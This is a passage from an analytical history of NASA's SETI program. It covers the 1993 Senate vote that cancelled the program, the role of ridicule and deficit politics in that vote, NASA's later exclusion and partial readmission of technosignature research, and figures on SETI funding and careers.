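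The attacks continued despite the program's name. On April 29, 1992, John Duncan, a Tennessee Republican, told the House that the Associated Press had described the program as "a search for space aliens", and called it a "ridiculous luxury" for a nation in financial trouble. NASA wanted $13.5 million for the program for the next year, about 0.1 percent of the agency's budget. The House adopted Duncan's amendment to an authorization bill, which sets out what an agency may spend but does not supply the money. Veggeberg used this episode to illustrate the giggle factor, which congressional staffers blamed for SETI's troubles. The staffers may have been right that mocking the program won publicity, even if they didn't know how many members voted for the amendment because of the mockery.

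The search began on Columbus Day, October 12, 1992, with one telescope in Puerto Rico and one in California. It was planned to last ten years and, according to the Australian research agency CSIRO, to cost $100 million.

### Bryan's amendment

At a hearing on the 1994 budget, Richard Bryan, a Democratic senator from Nevada, told NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, that something in it did not "pass the smell test". The broadcaster KQED reports that Jill Tarter, the survey's project scientist, watched this on television and knew that Bryan meant SETI. Goldin was fairly new to the job and later said he had known little about the program and wished someone had warned him. Bryan may have meant that the subject was absurd, that NASA was hiding a program Congress disliked behind a dull name, or both.

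On September 22, 1993, the Senate sided with Bryan, 77 to 23, on his amendment to an $87 billion bill that funded NASA along with housing, veterans' programs and other agencies. The amendment removed $12.3 million, or about 14 cents of every $1,000 in the bill. *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993), a news report from the American Institute of Physics, gives the result as 23–77. The U.S. Senate's list of votes shows that the vote was on a motion to table the amendment, or set it aside, so the 23 votes were against Bryan.

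AIP's *Conference Report Language on NASA* (1993) records that House and Senate negotiators agreed on October 1 to leave SETI $1 million, which NASA could use only to close the program down. This saved about $11.3 million that year. NASA told The Independent (*Message to ET*) that about 50 scientists would lose their jobs. John Rummel, one of the program's scientists, warned that the search would be impossible to restart in later years because commercial transmissions would drown out any faint signal. But the private SETI Institute raised enough in donations to resume part of the search in Australia in February 1995.

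### What Bryan said

Writers have quoted Bryan in several ways. Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018) quotes him as saying, after Congress approved a NASA funding bill, that the "Great Martian Chase may finally come to an end". Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* quotes him as hoping for "the end of Martian hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". Many retellings add a line saying that no flying saucer has applied for Federal Aviation Administration approval.

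The earliest of these reports, by Steve Connor, appeared in The Independent on October 8, 1993. Connor quotes Bryan on the "great Martian chase" and on the failure to "bag a single little green fellow". But he attributes the line about flying saucers to Bryan's press secretary, Jim Mulhall, and his version has "flight clearance" instead of aviation approval. Nextgov dated the first remark too late, because Congress had not yet approved the negotiated bill when The Independent printed the phrase. The House had rejected the bill on October 6, for reasons unconnected with SETI.

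The evidence that Bryan spoke of the Martian chase and the little green fellow is therefore strong. The flying saucer joke probably came from his office, and either man may have used it. The hunting season line may also be genuine, but it is safer to treat it as a second remark than as the correct version of the first. All these lines sound written for reporters, which fits what the staffers had said about publicity a year earlier.

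### The deficit

The main scholarly account of the cancellation is Garber's 1999 article *Searching for Good Science*, which NASA recommends to interested readers. Garber blamed a combination of alarm about the deficit, a lack of support from other scientists and aerospace contractors, SETI's unfounded association with unscientific subjects, and bad timing. The other votes of 1993 help show how much each cause may have mattered.

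Congress was under pressure to cut the budget that year. An AIP report called the pressure "overwhelming" and listed programs Congress had eliminated, from a new rocket motor for the space shuttle to subsidies for honey and wool. Congress also canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that the government expected to cost nearly $11 billion. A spokesman for its laboratory said it had become "a symbol for cutting the budget deficit". The cancellation suggests that budget pressure could end a science project even if no one ridiculed it.

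Bryan was looking for things to cut. In July he had tried to reduce a program that promoted American farm products, and the day after the SETI vote he targeted price supports for wool and mohair. SETI fits this pattern, and Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth* likewise describes the cancellation as one of Congress's "token budget cuts".

But the deficit does not explain why the Senate chose to cut SETI that week. On September 21 it had voted 59 to 40 against canceling the space station, for which the bill provided almost $2 billion. In the last recorded vote before the one on SETI, 53 senators voted to keep the rocket motor, for which NASA wanted $313 million that year, about 25 times SETI's budget. Since 77 of the 100 senators then voted against SETI, at least 30 must have voted to keep the motor and end the search, which a general wish to save money cannot explain.

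### Jobs and defenders

The debate on the rocket motor in the Congressional Record (1993) shows that the motor's supporters could point to a large factory and a danger to astronauts' lives, while SETI had no comparable arguments in its favor. Howell Heflin of Alabama admitted a "parochial interest" in a plant in Mississippi, four miles from his state's border, that was to employ 1,200 people permanently. Trent Lott said that Mississippi, the poorest state in the country, needed the jobs and had already spent $60 million of its own on roads, schools and other improvements. Robert Bennett of Utah, who spoke against the new motor, had a parochial interest too, because a Utah factory made the existing one. Several senators also argued that the new motor would protect astronauts from another disaster like the loss of *Challenger* in 1986.

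Barbara Mikulski, the Democrat in charge of the bill, and Phil Gramm, the senior Republican working on it with her, made impassioned speeches for SETI in the Senate, as did Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia. Mikulski and Gramm had helped save the space station the day before. Their failure to save SETI's funding suggests that senior supporters were not enough when few other senators had anything to lose from the cut.

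Powerful supporters could not always save a program, either. The House rejected the negotiated bill because it still paid for the rocket motor, and Congress ended that project within weeks. A small program could also lose money without being ridiculed. The negotiators cut $13 million, slightly more than SETI's budget, from a consortium that distributed information about earth science. But they were willing to pay for some new space research. The same agreement added $64.3 million for missions to Mars and an asteroid, and $2 million to study whether NASA should set up two new institutes.

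### Doubts about the science and about NASA

The surviving remarks from 1993 contain little argument about the science. Bryan did give a reason, that NASA had spent millions and found no aliens, but the agency was less than a year into a planned ten-year search, so finding nothing meant little. Proxmire had made a better case in 1981 and in a letter that November, in which he doubted that a signal would contain useful technology even if scientists could decipher it.

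Garber thought virtually everyone who was well informed accepted SETI as valid science. That claim is too strong if it means they thought SETI was worth the money, since Tipler and the biologist Ernst Mayr knew the subject and still opposed it. Senators could have read such critics and voted against SETI, but doubts about the science do not explain why the vote went so badly in 1993. Congress had paid for SETI through most of the 1980s, when Tipler's argument was already well known.

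Distrust of NASA may have mattered more. The agency had kept SETI going after Congress once refused to fund it, and later gave it a name that did not mention aliens. NASA's reputation was also unusually poor in September 1993 because it had lost contact with the Mars Observer spacecraft the month before. AIP's *Senate Appropriations Report on NASA* (1993) describes a committee report that called the loss a serious blow to NASA's credibility with Congress. Distrust is therefore a plausible motive for Bryan's amendment, but none of his surviving remarks clearly link it to the 1981 quarrel or the lost spacecraft.

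### How much ridicule mattered

Ridicule probably hurt SETI by making it politically easy to vote against. A senator who voted to close a rocket plant had to explain the lost jobs, and perhaps the risk to astronauts, but one who voted against SETI could repeat a joke about Martians. On this view, the giggle factor and the shortage of defenders were parts of the same political weakness. Bryan had reason to look for cuts because of the deficit, and the jokes helped make SETI a convenient target.

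The political record cannot show how many votes the jokes changed. The roll call lists how each senator voted but not why, and only a few of the 100 explained their votes publicly. Those explanations are also unreliable, because a politician may joke about a program to get attention for a budget cut, or cite concern for the taxpayer to hide contempt for the program. Private memos written before the vote would be better evidence, as would early interviews with some of the 77. The most useful comparison would be a program unrelated to aliens that had the same budget, the same lack of contractors and an equally uncertain result. The earth science consortium is the closest match in these budgets, and it lost money too, though its reasons may have been unrelated to SETI's.

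In Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*, Tarter says that the National Science Foundation's call for research proposals explicitly excluded SETI from 1993 until supporters got the ban removed. This ban is hard to blame on the deficit, because excluding one subject does not reduce a foundation's budget when it can give the same money to other research. The officials responsible may have found SETI ridiculous, or they may have thought it was good science but feared how Congress would react if they funded it.

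## What documents and fieldwork show about astrobiology's separation from SETI

The National Science Foundation dropped its ban on SETI proposals in 2000, after Congress intervened. *Three Versions of the Third Law* (Tarter, Rummel and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2001 Ed Weiler, a senior NASA official, told a House subcommittee that the law no longer stopped NASA from funding SETI and that the agency judged such proposals fairly. But in 2013 NASA began telling scientists not to send it proposals about signals from intelligent life, and in 2015 it published an astrobiology strategy that placed traditional SETI outside the field. Because officials wrote these documents at the time, they are better evidence of distancing than later memories, but they give few reasons for it.

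### NASA's changing rules

Tarter and colleagues traced how NASA's long-term plans for astrobiology and its calls for research proposals treated SETI. They all led or advised SETI organizations and wanted the exclusion lifted, but their evidence is mainly quotations that anyone can check. The last row of the table comes from Wright's description of the calls that NASA amended after a 2018 workshop.

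| Date | Document | Treatment of SETI |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Astrobiology roadmap | Not mentioned |
| 2003 | Astrobiology roadmap | Included, with a request for better ways to detect distant technological civilizations |
| 2008 | Astrobiology roadmap | Included, as "biosignatures of distant technologies" |
| 2008 | Call for proposals | Invited work on planetary systems that might harbor intelligent life |
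| 2009 | Call for proposals | Moved to two other programs, whose own descriptions did not mention it |
| 2010–2011 | Calls for proposals | Invited by the main astrobiology program |
| 2013–2016 | Calls for proposals | Excluded |
| 2015 | Astrobiology strategy | "Not part of astrobiology" |
| 2017 | Call for proposals | Still excluded, but the same call accepted research on "nonradio 'technosignatures'" |
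| Early 2019 | Amended 2018 calls | Technosignatures invited, though one program still excluded radio and microwave signals |

In 2013, NASA excluded proposals to identify or characterize the signals or properties of planets "that may harbor intelligent life". Its exoplanet program also declared SETI outside its scope. The 2008 roadmap was still NASA's current plan, so for about two years the agency refused to consider work that the plan recommended. If NASA had reached a settled scientific judgment against SETI, it probably would not have reversed itself so many times. But in its calls for proposals, NASA said only that it did not want such work "at this time", and a shortage of money might also explain that wording.

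The 2015 strategy was inconsistent too. On page 76 it advised astrobiologists to be aware that technology might have caused anomalies on other planets, but on page 150 it excluded traditional SETI. Wright took this to mean that NASA would at best tolerate astrobiologists who wondered whether an odd result was technological, but would not help them design a search for signs of technology.

Tarter and colleagues objected that the exclusion ruled out a kind of evidence NASA had already used successfully. When the Galileo spacecraft flew past Earth, Carl Sagan and others checked whether its instruments could detect life here, and narrow-band radio transmissions were among the strongest signs they found. This is a good example, but its timing favors SETI. Earth has had microbes for billions of years and radio transmitters for little more than a century, so a spacecraft arriving at a random moment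 in the planet's history would almost certainly have detected no radio transmissions.

### NASA's reasons and Wright's replies

In the sentence that excluded SETI, NASA also described it as "currently well-funded by private sources". Wright replied that private funding has no bearing on whether a subject belongs to astrobiology, and that the claim was also wrong. The investor Yuri Milner had pledged up to $100 million over ten years for the SETI project Breakthrough Listen, but it was spending far less than that and used only a few well-tested methods. Other donors had not given enough to finish or run the Allen Telescope Array, a group of radio dishes in California built for SETI.

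The dates also weaken NASA's explanation, since Milner announced his gift in 2015, two years after the exclusion first appeared. The House Science Committee's *Astrobiology and the Search for Life in the Universe* (2014) records the astronomer Seth Shostak telling Congress in May 2014 that fewer people in the world did SETI for a living than were sitting in any one row of the audience behind him. An agency with limited money can still reasonably give radio searches a low priority if donors already support them, but that doesn't justify refusing to read proposals for the kinds of search that donors had mostly ignored.

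NASA gave another reason in 2019, after its inspector general mildly criticized it for not funding searches for technosignatures. The agency said that no decadal survey since 1991 had recommended that it invest in SETI. The National Academies conduct these surveys every ten years to ask scientists what the government should fund. The 2001 and 2010 surveys had supported SETI in general terms, and a 2010 panel called a signal from intelligent beings the most certain sign of extraterrestrial life, though a long shot. Wright complained that NASA was using vague praise as a reason not to fund SETI. NASA was right that praise is not a recommendation to fund SETI, but it was also relying on the funding loop Wright had described, which its own rules had helped sustain.

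Wright also suggested five motives that NASA had not stated, and answered each.

- NASA might fear public censure, because some people confuse SETI with UFO reports and campy science fiction. Wright replied that this attitude harms all of science and should not influence what the country funds.
- A search might seem worthless unless it finds aliens. Wright replied that false alarms had turned out to be new kinds of natural object, including pulsars, which astronomers half-jokingly labeled "LGM" for little green men. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the astronomers who found pulsars were not searching for aliens.
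- Decades of silence might suggest that there is nothing to find. Wright replied that searches had barely begun. By one estimate, telescopes had spent less than 24 hours in total on the part of the sky that produced the "Wow! signal", the most famous unexplained candidate.
- SETI might seem more speculative than the search for biosignatures. Wright replied that astrobiology had once faced the same complaint, and that its defenders had pointed out that astrophysicists looked for black holes for decades before they had compelling evidence of them.
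- SETI might seem to be a job for radio telescopes on the ground, with little for a space agency to do. Wright replied that astronomers had already searched data from several of NASA's space telescopes for waste heat and large artificial structures.

Only the first of these motives involves the giggle factor. The others are doubts about SETI's merits or about NASA's role, which a NASA official could hold without finding SETI funny. Wright was guessing at the motives of people he disagreed with, so his list can't establish how much each motive mattered.

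### Seager's testimony to Congress

In December 2013 a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on astrobiology. Steven Palazzo, a Republican from Mississippi, said that good programs were competing for shrinking budgets and asked what would get Congress to focus more on Earth-like planets. Sara Seager, an astrophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, answered that it would help to send a strong message that the field "is legitimate science now" and added that "we are not like searching for aliens or looking for UFOs". She said astrobiologists were using standard astronomy and models that had already worked for the atmospheres of Earth and other planets.

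The occasion fits Gieryn's theory, since a scientist was distinguishing her field from a less respected one while a politician asked about money. But Seager never mentioned SETI, and she described her own work accurately, since she studies gases that living things release into a planet's atmosphere. Earlier in the hearing she had told the committee that such a gas would not show whether intelligent beings or single-celled bacteria had made it, so she was not denying that there might be intelligent life. The remark is good evidence that she expected politicians to confuse her work with UFO stories, but it shows little about her opinion of SETI. It may still have hurt SETI, because SETI researchers do search for aliens, and a listener who took her literally would have grouped them with people looking for UFOs.

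Another witness at the same table, former NASA chief historian Steven Dick, asked Congress to help repair the "artificial programmatic divorce" between the search for microbes and the search for intelligent life. He said that nothing forbade NASA from funding SETI, but that the agency knew Congress had discouraged it 20 years earlier. The chairman, Texas Republican Lamar Smith, replied that there was more interest now.

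Smith's committee later treated SETI as part of astrobiology while NASA excluded it. The only witnesses at its astrobiology hearing in May 2014 were two SETI researchers, Shostak and Dan Werthimer. Shostak admitted that aliens in films and on television gave his subject "a certain giggle factor", but compared the search to the voyages of Magellan and Cook. The witnesses listed for another astrobiology hearing, in September 2015, included the director of Berkeley's SETI center and NASA's chief scientist (House Science Committee, 2015).

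NASA's officials may therefore have overestimated how hostile Congress still was, but they had some reason for caution. Politicians risk little by inviting an astronomer to talk, and a friendly chairman of one committee could not protect NASA's budget from everyone else. Wright says that Senator Bryan, who led the attack on SETI in 1993, had quietly let it be known that NASA's entire budget would be at risk if it ever included SETI again. If so, the officials feared a specific punishment as well as ridicule. But Wright was writing 26 years later and gives no source for the threat.

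### Fieldwork at NASA

Ostrowska's doctoral thesis, *Life and AI at NASA* (2026), examines how NASA scientists talk about the search for life. She observed researchers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, attended conferences, interviewed scientists and engineers, and read planning documents. The thesis is mainly about software for planetary missions, and SETI takes up only part of one chapter.

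When Ostrowska asked Goddard scientists about detecting life, they usually assumed she meant microbes, and technosignatures rarely came up. One exception was a planetary scientist she calls Michael, who asked whether she meant biological or technological life and said he would consider both. His page on NASA's website described him as dedicated to technosignatures. In one paper he argued that they were as worthy of study as biosignatures, and Ostrowska takes his need to argue this as a sign that biosignatures had higher standing. But his case also shows that a scientist could work openly on technosignatures inside NASA.

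A former director, whom she calls Paul, gave the most direct account of the agency's caution. He thought it was easier to make a case for microbes somewhere in the universe than for beings like us who build radio stations. He then imitated a senator laughing at the search ("he he, do something useful") and said he thought "NASA treads carefully there". He expressed his own doubt about SETI's merits, recalled other people's ridicule, and described the agency's fear of it, but did not say which mattered most.

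Ostrowska concludes that NASA keeps SETI at a distance to avoid guilt by association. Her strongest evidence is the sentence in the 2015 strategy. She also counted 180 uses of "biosignatures" in that document, four of "SETI" and three of "technosignatures". The count shows what NASA was working on but not why, since a subject with very few researchers would get few mentions even if everyone respected it. She does not report interviewing anyone who wrote the sentence. Mary Voytek, who ran NASA's astrobiology program, had told Congress that scientists from universities and private institutions helped write these plans, so the wording may have come from outside the agency.

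The fieldwork also suggests that NASA's scientists were wary of failure as well as ridicule. They often spoke of studying "habitability" and "organic molecules" rather than looking for life. In 1976 NASA had landed two Viking spacecraft on Mars with experiments to detect life. Many people regarded the result as a failure, and Ostrowska writes that NASA then lost its funding for Mars missions for two decades. A scientist she calls Lu thought that someone in government had been uncomfortable about describing the later Curiosity rover as a search for life, although Lu also pointed out that scientists did not yet agree on which instruments could prove that life was there. A mission to study whether Mars was habitable can succeed without finding life. NASA may have been wary of SETI partly for the same reason, since a SETI search that detects no signal is hard to present as a success.

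### How SETI researchers claimed to be scientific

The sociologist Marcheselli (2018), in *Life as-we-don't-know-it*, looked at the boundary from SETI's side. She attended conferences and an undergraduate course, visited observatories, laboratories and field sites, and interviewed scientists including Jill Tarter and Frank Drake. Drake told her that when he was young it was "a taboo subject" for an astronomer to believe in life in space. He got around this because the director of his observatory, Otto Struve, shared the belief and was so eminent that nobody dared to criticize Struve for it. Ostrowska, citing Steven Dick, writes that the dozen scientists who met at Green Bank in 1961 to discuss the search agreed to keep the meeting secret because they knew it would be controversial.

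Drake wrote an equation to organize that meeting. It estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy whose signals we could detect:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of suitable stars that form each year, fp the fraction of them with planets, and ne the average number of suitable planets around each star with planets. Life begins on a fraction fl of these suitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction fi of the planets with life, and a fraction fc of the intelligent species develop detectable technology. L is the average number of years for which they transmit. Suppose the first three terms multiply to one suitable planet a year, life always begins, one in 100 planets with life produces a civilization that transmits, and each civilization transmits for 10,000 years. Then N, the number of civilizations transmitting at any one time, is 100. If life begins on only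 one suitable planet in a million, N falls to 0.0001, and we are probably alone.

The equation could not be solved, because nobody knew most of the terms. Marcheselli argues that its value was social, because it gave astronomers, biologists and engineers separate parts of one problem and its mathematical form helped to separate SETI from religion and pseudoscience. Drake told her that real numbers, such as the strength of signal a telescope could detect, had given the subject credibility. "It really sounded scientific", he said, and more people joined. Tarter recalled being excited that scientists and engineers could now try to answer a question that people had previously put to priests and philosophers. Marcheselli developed her analysis in a 2024 article, which Ostrowska cites for the finding that the language of probability had helped SETI survive since 1961.

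Marcheselli believes this argument was losing its force by the 1990s. SETI's supporters had often assumed that life begins wherever conditions allow, while biologists increasingly saw the origin of life as a hard problem. Biology was also becoming the most prestigious science, with projects such as the mapping of the human genome. On this account, SETI declined partly because experts came to doubt its main argument on the merits, which is different from ridiculing it. Her main example of the biologists' objections is a debate between Sagan and Ernst Mayr, which she places in the late 1970s. But her own footnote dates its publication to 1995, two years after Congress canceled NASA's search, so the debate shows what a leading biologist thought but cannot have influenced the vote.

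### SETI's own line against UFOs

SETI researchers treated UFO research much as astrobiologists treated SETI. In a 2019 paper that asked for federal support and had 126 endorsers, Wright blamed NASA's reluctance partly on the confusion of SETI with "non-scientific topics such as UFOs". Like Seager in her testimony, Wright was trying to win public support for a field and assured his audience that it had nothing to do with UFOs.

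The line between SETI and UFO research is easier to defend than the line between astrobiology and SETI. Astrobiologists and SETI researchers both make observations that another team can repeat, whereas UFO investigators have mostly had only testimony. But this is a difference in method, and Wright used his phrase to dismiss a topic. A scientist who set up calibrated cameras to record unusual objects in the sky would be studying UFOs with ordinary scientific methods. Wright had asked NASA to judge SETI by its methods and not by its associations, and by the same standard he would have to judge the camera project by its methods too.

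### The move to "technosignatures"

SETI's supporters gave several reasons for using the word "technosignatures". Centauri Dreams' *SETI's Charismatic Megafauna* (2019) reports Tarter's view that the old name misled people about what scientists in the field do. Wright adds that people at NASA and elsewhere were unsure whether "SETI" meant searching by radio, the SETI Institute in California, or the whole field. The new word was therefore more accurate as well as more respectable. Centauri Dreams also called it conceivable that NASA would fund projects that mentioned technosignatures while still passing over those that mentioned SETI.

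In 2018 both the House and the Senate considered bills that described the search for technosignatures as part of NASA's mission, according to Wright's *Searches for Technosignatures in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2019). Neither bill passed, but NASA had expected that it might have to act on them and had little expertise of its own, so it held a three-day workshop in Houston that September. NASA's *Technosignatures and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) credits Congress, and especially Lamar Smith, with requesting the meeting. The participants' report, *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures*, says the purpose was to learn about the state of the field and what role NASA might play.

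Speakers at the workshop discussed many kinds of evidence besides radio signals. A telescope might detect the waste heat of large cities, or industrial pollutants in a planet's atmosphere, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. Michael New, a NASA official, told the participants that the time was "really ripe scientifically" for another look at the subject. He also said that the new word "technosignatures" was "freighted with less history" and provoked fewer "antibodies" at the agency, though this was his personal view of his colleagues.

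After the workshop NASA removed most of the exclusions, and early in 2019 it invited proposals on technosignatures in its exoplanet and exobiology programs. The exobiology program still refused radio and microwave searches, and Wright could see no reason for this except institutional inertia. The refusal makes more sense if NASA's officials were avoiding a repeat of the radio program that Congress had canceled than if they mainly feared jokes about aliens. Such a fear would have given them little reason to accept a search for alien air pollution and reject one for alien radio. They may also have thought that radio astronomy was a job for other agencies or private donors.

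The new name probably helped, but Wright's evidence cannot separate its effect from that of simultaneous pressure from Congress. NASA had already accepted non-radio technosignatures in its 2017 call, before the bills and the workshop, which suggests that some officials were open to the subject under its new name. Congress remained unwilling to pay for searches, and a 2019 proposal to give NASA $10 million a year for searches in partnership with private donors failed in committee.

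Wright counted four NASA grants for actual searches between 1993 and early 2019, and a later count by the UCLA researchers reached 11 by 2024. The two counts may not use the same rules, but the difference suggests that NASA funded the field more often after it changed its calls for proposals.

### NASA's position since 2019

Technosignatures have gained a small place in some of the plans that guide NASA. Sheikh and Kopparapu (2022), in *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Astro2020 Report*, note that a panel of the latest astronomy survey named technosignatures alongside biosignatures as possible evidence of life and asked for care in ruling out false alarms. Kopparapu worked at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and both were writing for a technosignatures working group in a NASA research network. They urged astronomers to list technosignatures among the scientific reasons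 for building new telescopes, so that a search could use instruments the government was already paying for. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) does the same for missions within the solar system, which might look for old alien artifacts.

The planetary science survey itself was less encouraging for them. Ostrowska reports that it runs to about 700 pages and mentions technosignatures only in an appendix. She counts this as further boundary-work by NASA, but the National Academies write these surveys to advise the agency. If the scientists who wrote this one left technosignatures out of the main text, some of the resistance comes from the scientific community and may reflect either stigma or doubt that a search would succeed. NASA can also still repeat its 2019 answer that no survey has recommended investing.

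Ostrowska concluded in 2026 that astrobiology at NASA still excludes technosignatures. This roughly fits the agency's priorities but overstates its rules, because her discussion omits the funding calls that NASA reopened in 2019. NASA scientists can study technosignatures and outside scientists can apply for money to do so, but the agency has no large program of its own to replace the one it lost in 1993.

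### Did distancing cause astrobiology's success?

Astrobiology grew quickly while SETI was struggling. Smith said at the 2013 hearing that scientists published fewer than 50 papers on astrobiology in 1995 and more than 500 in 2012, while citations rose from under 500 to almost 12,000. Part of this growth may reflect a change of name. Researchers had previously called much of the field exobiology, and "astrobiology" only became the usual name in the 1990s, so a count that relied on the new word would have risen even if the amount of research had not.

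Astrobiologists also had important discoveries to work on. In October 1995 the Swiss astronomers Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced the first known planet orbiting another Sun-like star. In August 1996 a team led by NASA scientists claimed to have found possible traces of ancient microbes in a Martian meteorite, ALH84001. Other scientists disputed the claim, but it gave NASA a reason to study what counts as a sign of life, and the agency began using the word "biosignature" during the controversy. NASA founded its astrobiology program in 1996. At the 2013 hearing Eddie Bernice Johnson, the committee's senior Democrat, attributed the program to the excitement of the Viking missions, new results in astronomy and planetary science, and advances in biology. She did not mention SETI, but politicians rarely cite what a program excluded when they explain its success.

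The order of events suggests that formally excluding SETI did not help astrobiology grow. Smith's figures end in 2012, the year before NASA first told scientists not to send it SETI proposals. For much of the period before that, NASA's roadmaps included SETI, and in 2008 its Astrobiology Institute funded a team whose proposal had a SETI component.

Quieter distancing could still have contributed to the separation at the start. After the 1993 cancellation, SETI became what Tarter and colleagues call a "4-letter S-word" at NASA headquarters, and the first astrobiology roadmap, in 1998, left it out. Officials were then asking for money for a new program, and including the search for alien radio signals among its goals might have revived the jokes.

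The new planets also strengthened the case for SETI, because they showed that another term in Drake's equation was not close to zero. If discoveries alone had decided which fields grew, SETI should have regained at least some of its public funding in the late 1990s. It did not, so something else must have held it back. That could have been ridicule, but the recent cancellation would have been enough to make officials cautious, as would biologists' doubts about intelligent life, and the meteorite helped only the search for microbes.

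Distancing is therefore easier to link to SETI's failure to recover than to astrobiology's success. NASA's exclusions kept SETI researchers from competing for grants, whereas astrobiology also had newly discovered planets, a disputed meteorite and NASA's willingness to pay for research on both. Letters and budget drafts from 1995 to 1998, when NASA was planning the astrobiology program, might show whether officials left SETI out to protect the program. A comparison with countries where politicians never fought over SETI would also help. If astrobiology grew just as fast there without distancing itself from SETI, American astrobiologists probably gained little from the separation.

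## What counts and personal accounts show about careers in SETI

By 2019 only five people in the United States had earned a doctorate in the physical sciences with a dissertation mainly about SETI. Wright listed them in the paper that asked for federal support for the field. Paul Horowitz trained four of the five at Harvard, where the work led to an observatory that looks for laser signals from other civilizations. The fifth, Andrew Siemion, studied at Berkeley and went on to direct Breakthrough Listen, the privately funded search. Only two of the five were still astronomers in 2019.

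The loss of NASA's program does not explain the shortage well, because all five people on the list graduated between 1998 and 2013, after Congress had canceled the program. None graduated while NASA was paying for SETI, through most of the 1980s and early 1990s. One professor who was willing to supervise students seems to have done more for training than NASA's program, whose money probably went mostly to equipment and the staff who built it.

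### Money and papers

Wright also counted nine federal grants for actual searches since 1993, four from NASA and five from the National Science Foundation, worth $4.7 million in all. Four of them, worth $2.6 million, paid for radio equipment and for SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to analyze radio data. The other five helped to run radio telescopes and pay for the science done with them. Wright calculated an average of about $260,000 a year over 18 years, because the first grant began in 2001. Over the 26 years since the cancellation, the average is about $180,000. The $4.7 million total is less than two-fifths of the $12.3 million that the Senate voted in 1993 to cut from SETI's funding for a single year.

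Eldadi and colleagues put NASA's recent astrobiology budget at about $65 million a year, which is 250 times Wright's higher average for SETI. The comparison is rough because the SETI figure includes money from the National Science Foundation, leaves out grants for theory, and covers earlier years, when a dollar bought more. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* gives an inflation-adjusted total for NASA's SETI funding alone from 1994 to 2024. That total averages about $180,000 a year, and the astrobiology budget is about 360 times as large.

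The field's literature was small too. A bibliography of everything published on SETI since about 1960 had fewer than 2,000 entries, and only 66 of them had more than 20 citations. Congress heard in 2013 that scientists had published more than 500 papers on astrobiology in 2012 alone, a rate that would match SETI's entire output in four years. SETI researchers did not know of each other's papers, which is a simpler explanation for the low citation counts than other scientists thinking little of the work. Wright said in Scientific American's *Space Alien Research Could Get Its First Grad Program* that he kept finding "hidden gems" that nobody had cited. Researchers had been exploring some of the same ideas over and over.

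### What has changed since 2019

Shortly before Penn State opened its SETI center in 2020, Scientific American reported that seven people had SETI doctorates. That figure is higher than Wright's, probably more because of a looser definition than because of new graduates, since Wright had left out an Australian degree and several theses with only a chapter or so on SETI. The number has probably grown since. Sofia Sheikh, who took Penn State's first graduate course in SETI in 2018, was planning a dissertation on the subject, and at least one more student there has since begun research on it.

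In 2019, Wright knew of two regular graduate courses on SETI, his own at Penn State and one at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The UCLA course was still running in 2026. About 200 undergraduates and 20 graduate students had taken it in ten years.

University posts are harder to count. The SETI Institute in California is the best-known employer, but the size of its staff is a poor measure of the field. *NASA Inspector General Audit of the SETI Institute* (2019) reports that the institute has expanded into astronomy, astrophysics and the study of planets around other stars. Donors have pledged about $3.5 million from their estates to Penn State's center, partly to pay for professorships and students' salaries. Wright said in 2025 that Penn State might be the only university that supports a SETI program itself.

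Federal money has grown since NASA invited technosignature proposals in 2019, but the agency has also tightened its rules. In 2022 its exoplanet program began to accept these proposals only if their focus was "the advancement of exoplanet science". Jean-Luc Margot, who runs the UCLA search, argues that this severely limits SETI's chances, because its purpose is to find other civilizations, not to study planets. The same program still gave Penn State $480,000 over three years in December 2024 to look for radio and laser signals. According to Penn State, the project is led by doctoral student Pinchen Fan, who took the grant as a sign of SETI's "growing scientific credibility".

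Six months later, Wright told an audience of local residents that federal cuts had put his funding in danger (Penn State, 2025). Private money is uncertain as well. Breakthrough Listen was always meant to last ten years, and Supercluster's *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* already treats the decade as over. Margot's group relies mainly on gifts from individuals and family foundations.

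### Why a small field is not proof of stigma

These numbers would look much the same whether astronomers laughed at SETI, respected it but had no money for it, or had considered it carefully and decided it was unlikely to work. The funding loop could also keep the field small after the original cause had gone.

The share of SETI proposals that succeed would be a more useful number. Suppose 10 scientists apply for SETI grants and 2 succeed, while 500 apply for other astrobiology grants and 100 succeed. SETI receives one-fiftieth as many grants, but reviewers approve 20 percent of the proposals in both groups. If they approved 20 percent of the other proposals but only 5 percent of SETI proposals of the same quality, stigma would be a likely explanation. The published counts include the grants NASA awarded but not the proposals it turned down. Even a complete list would be of little use for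 judging reviewers from 2013 to 2016, because NASA had told scientists not to submit SETI proposals.

Fear about careers can be widespread even in a respectable field such as astrobiology. Dzurilla, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain*, analyzed answers from 142 people, mostly students and young researchers, between November 2025 and February 2026. Of those who answered the question, 93.6 percent were worried about their careers in science. More than half of the doctoral students, postdocs and junior scientists either did not plan to stay in academia or were unsure. Respondents had reason to worry because the government had delayed or canceled grants, and 89 percent said this had affected their future careers.

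The survey went out through mailing lists, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Only seven junior faculty members responded, so the finding that most of them planned to stay is based on about six people. Even so, the survey is a reason not to read too much into gloom among SETI researchers. Astrobiologists have had decades of NASA support and a good reputation in Congress, yet nearly all who answered were worried. A SETI student who fears for her career may be in the same position as any other young scientist whose field depends on federal grants.

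SETI might also suffer because it draws on several disciplines, including astronomy, engineering, biology and the social sciences. Dzurilla and colleagues cite a study of more than 18,000 Australian grant proposals in which the more interdisciplinary ones were less likely to win funding. In another study, of 154,000 researchers, those with the most interdisciplinary papers stopped publishing much earlier in their careers. Some of SETI's trouble may therefore have nothing to do with its subject. However, astrobiology is also interdisciplinary and it grew quickly, so this cannot account for most of the gap between the two fields.

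### Warnings and interviews

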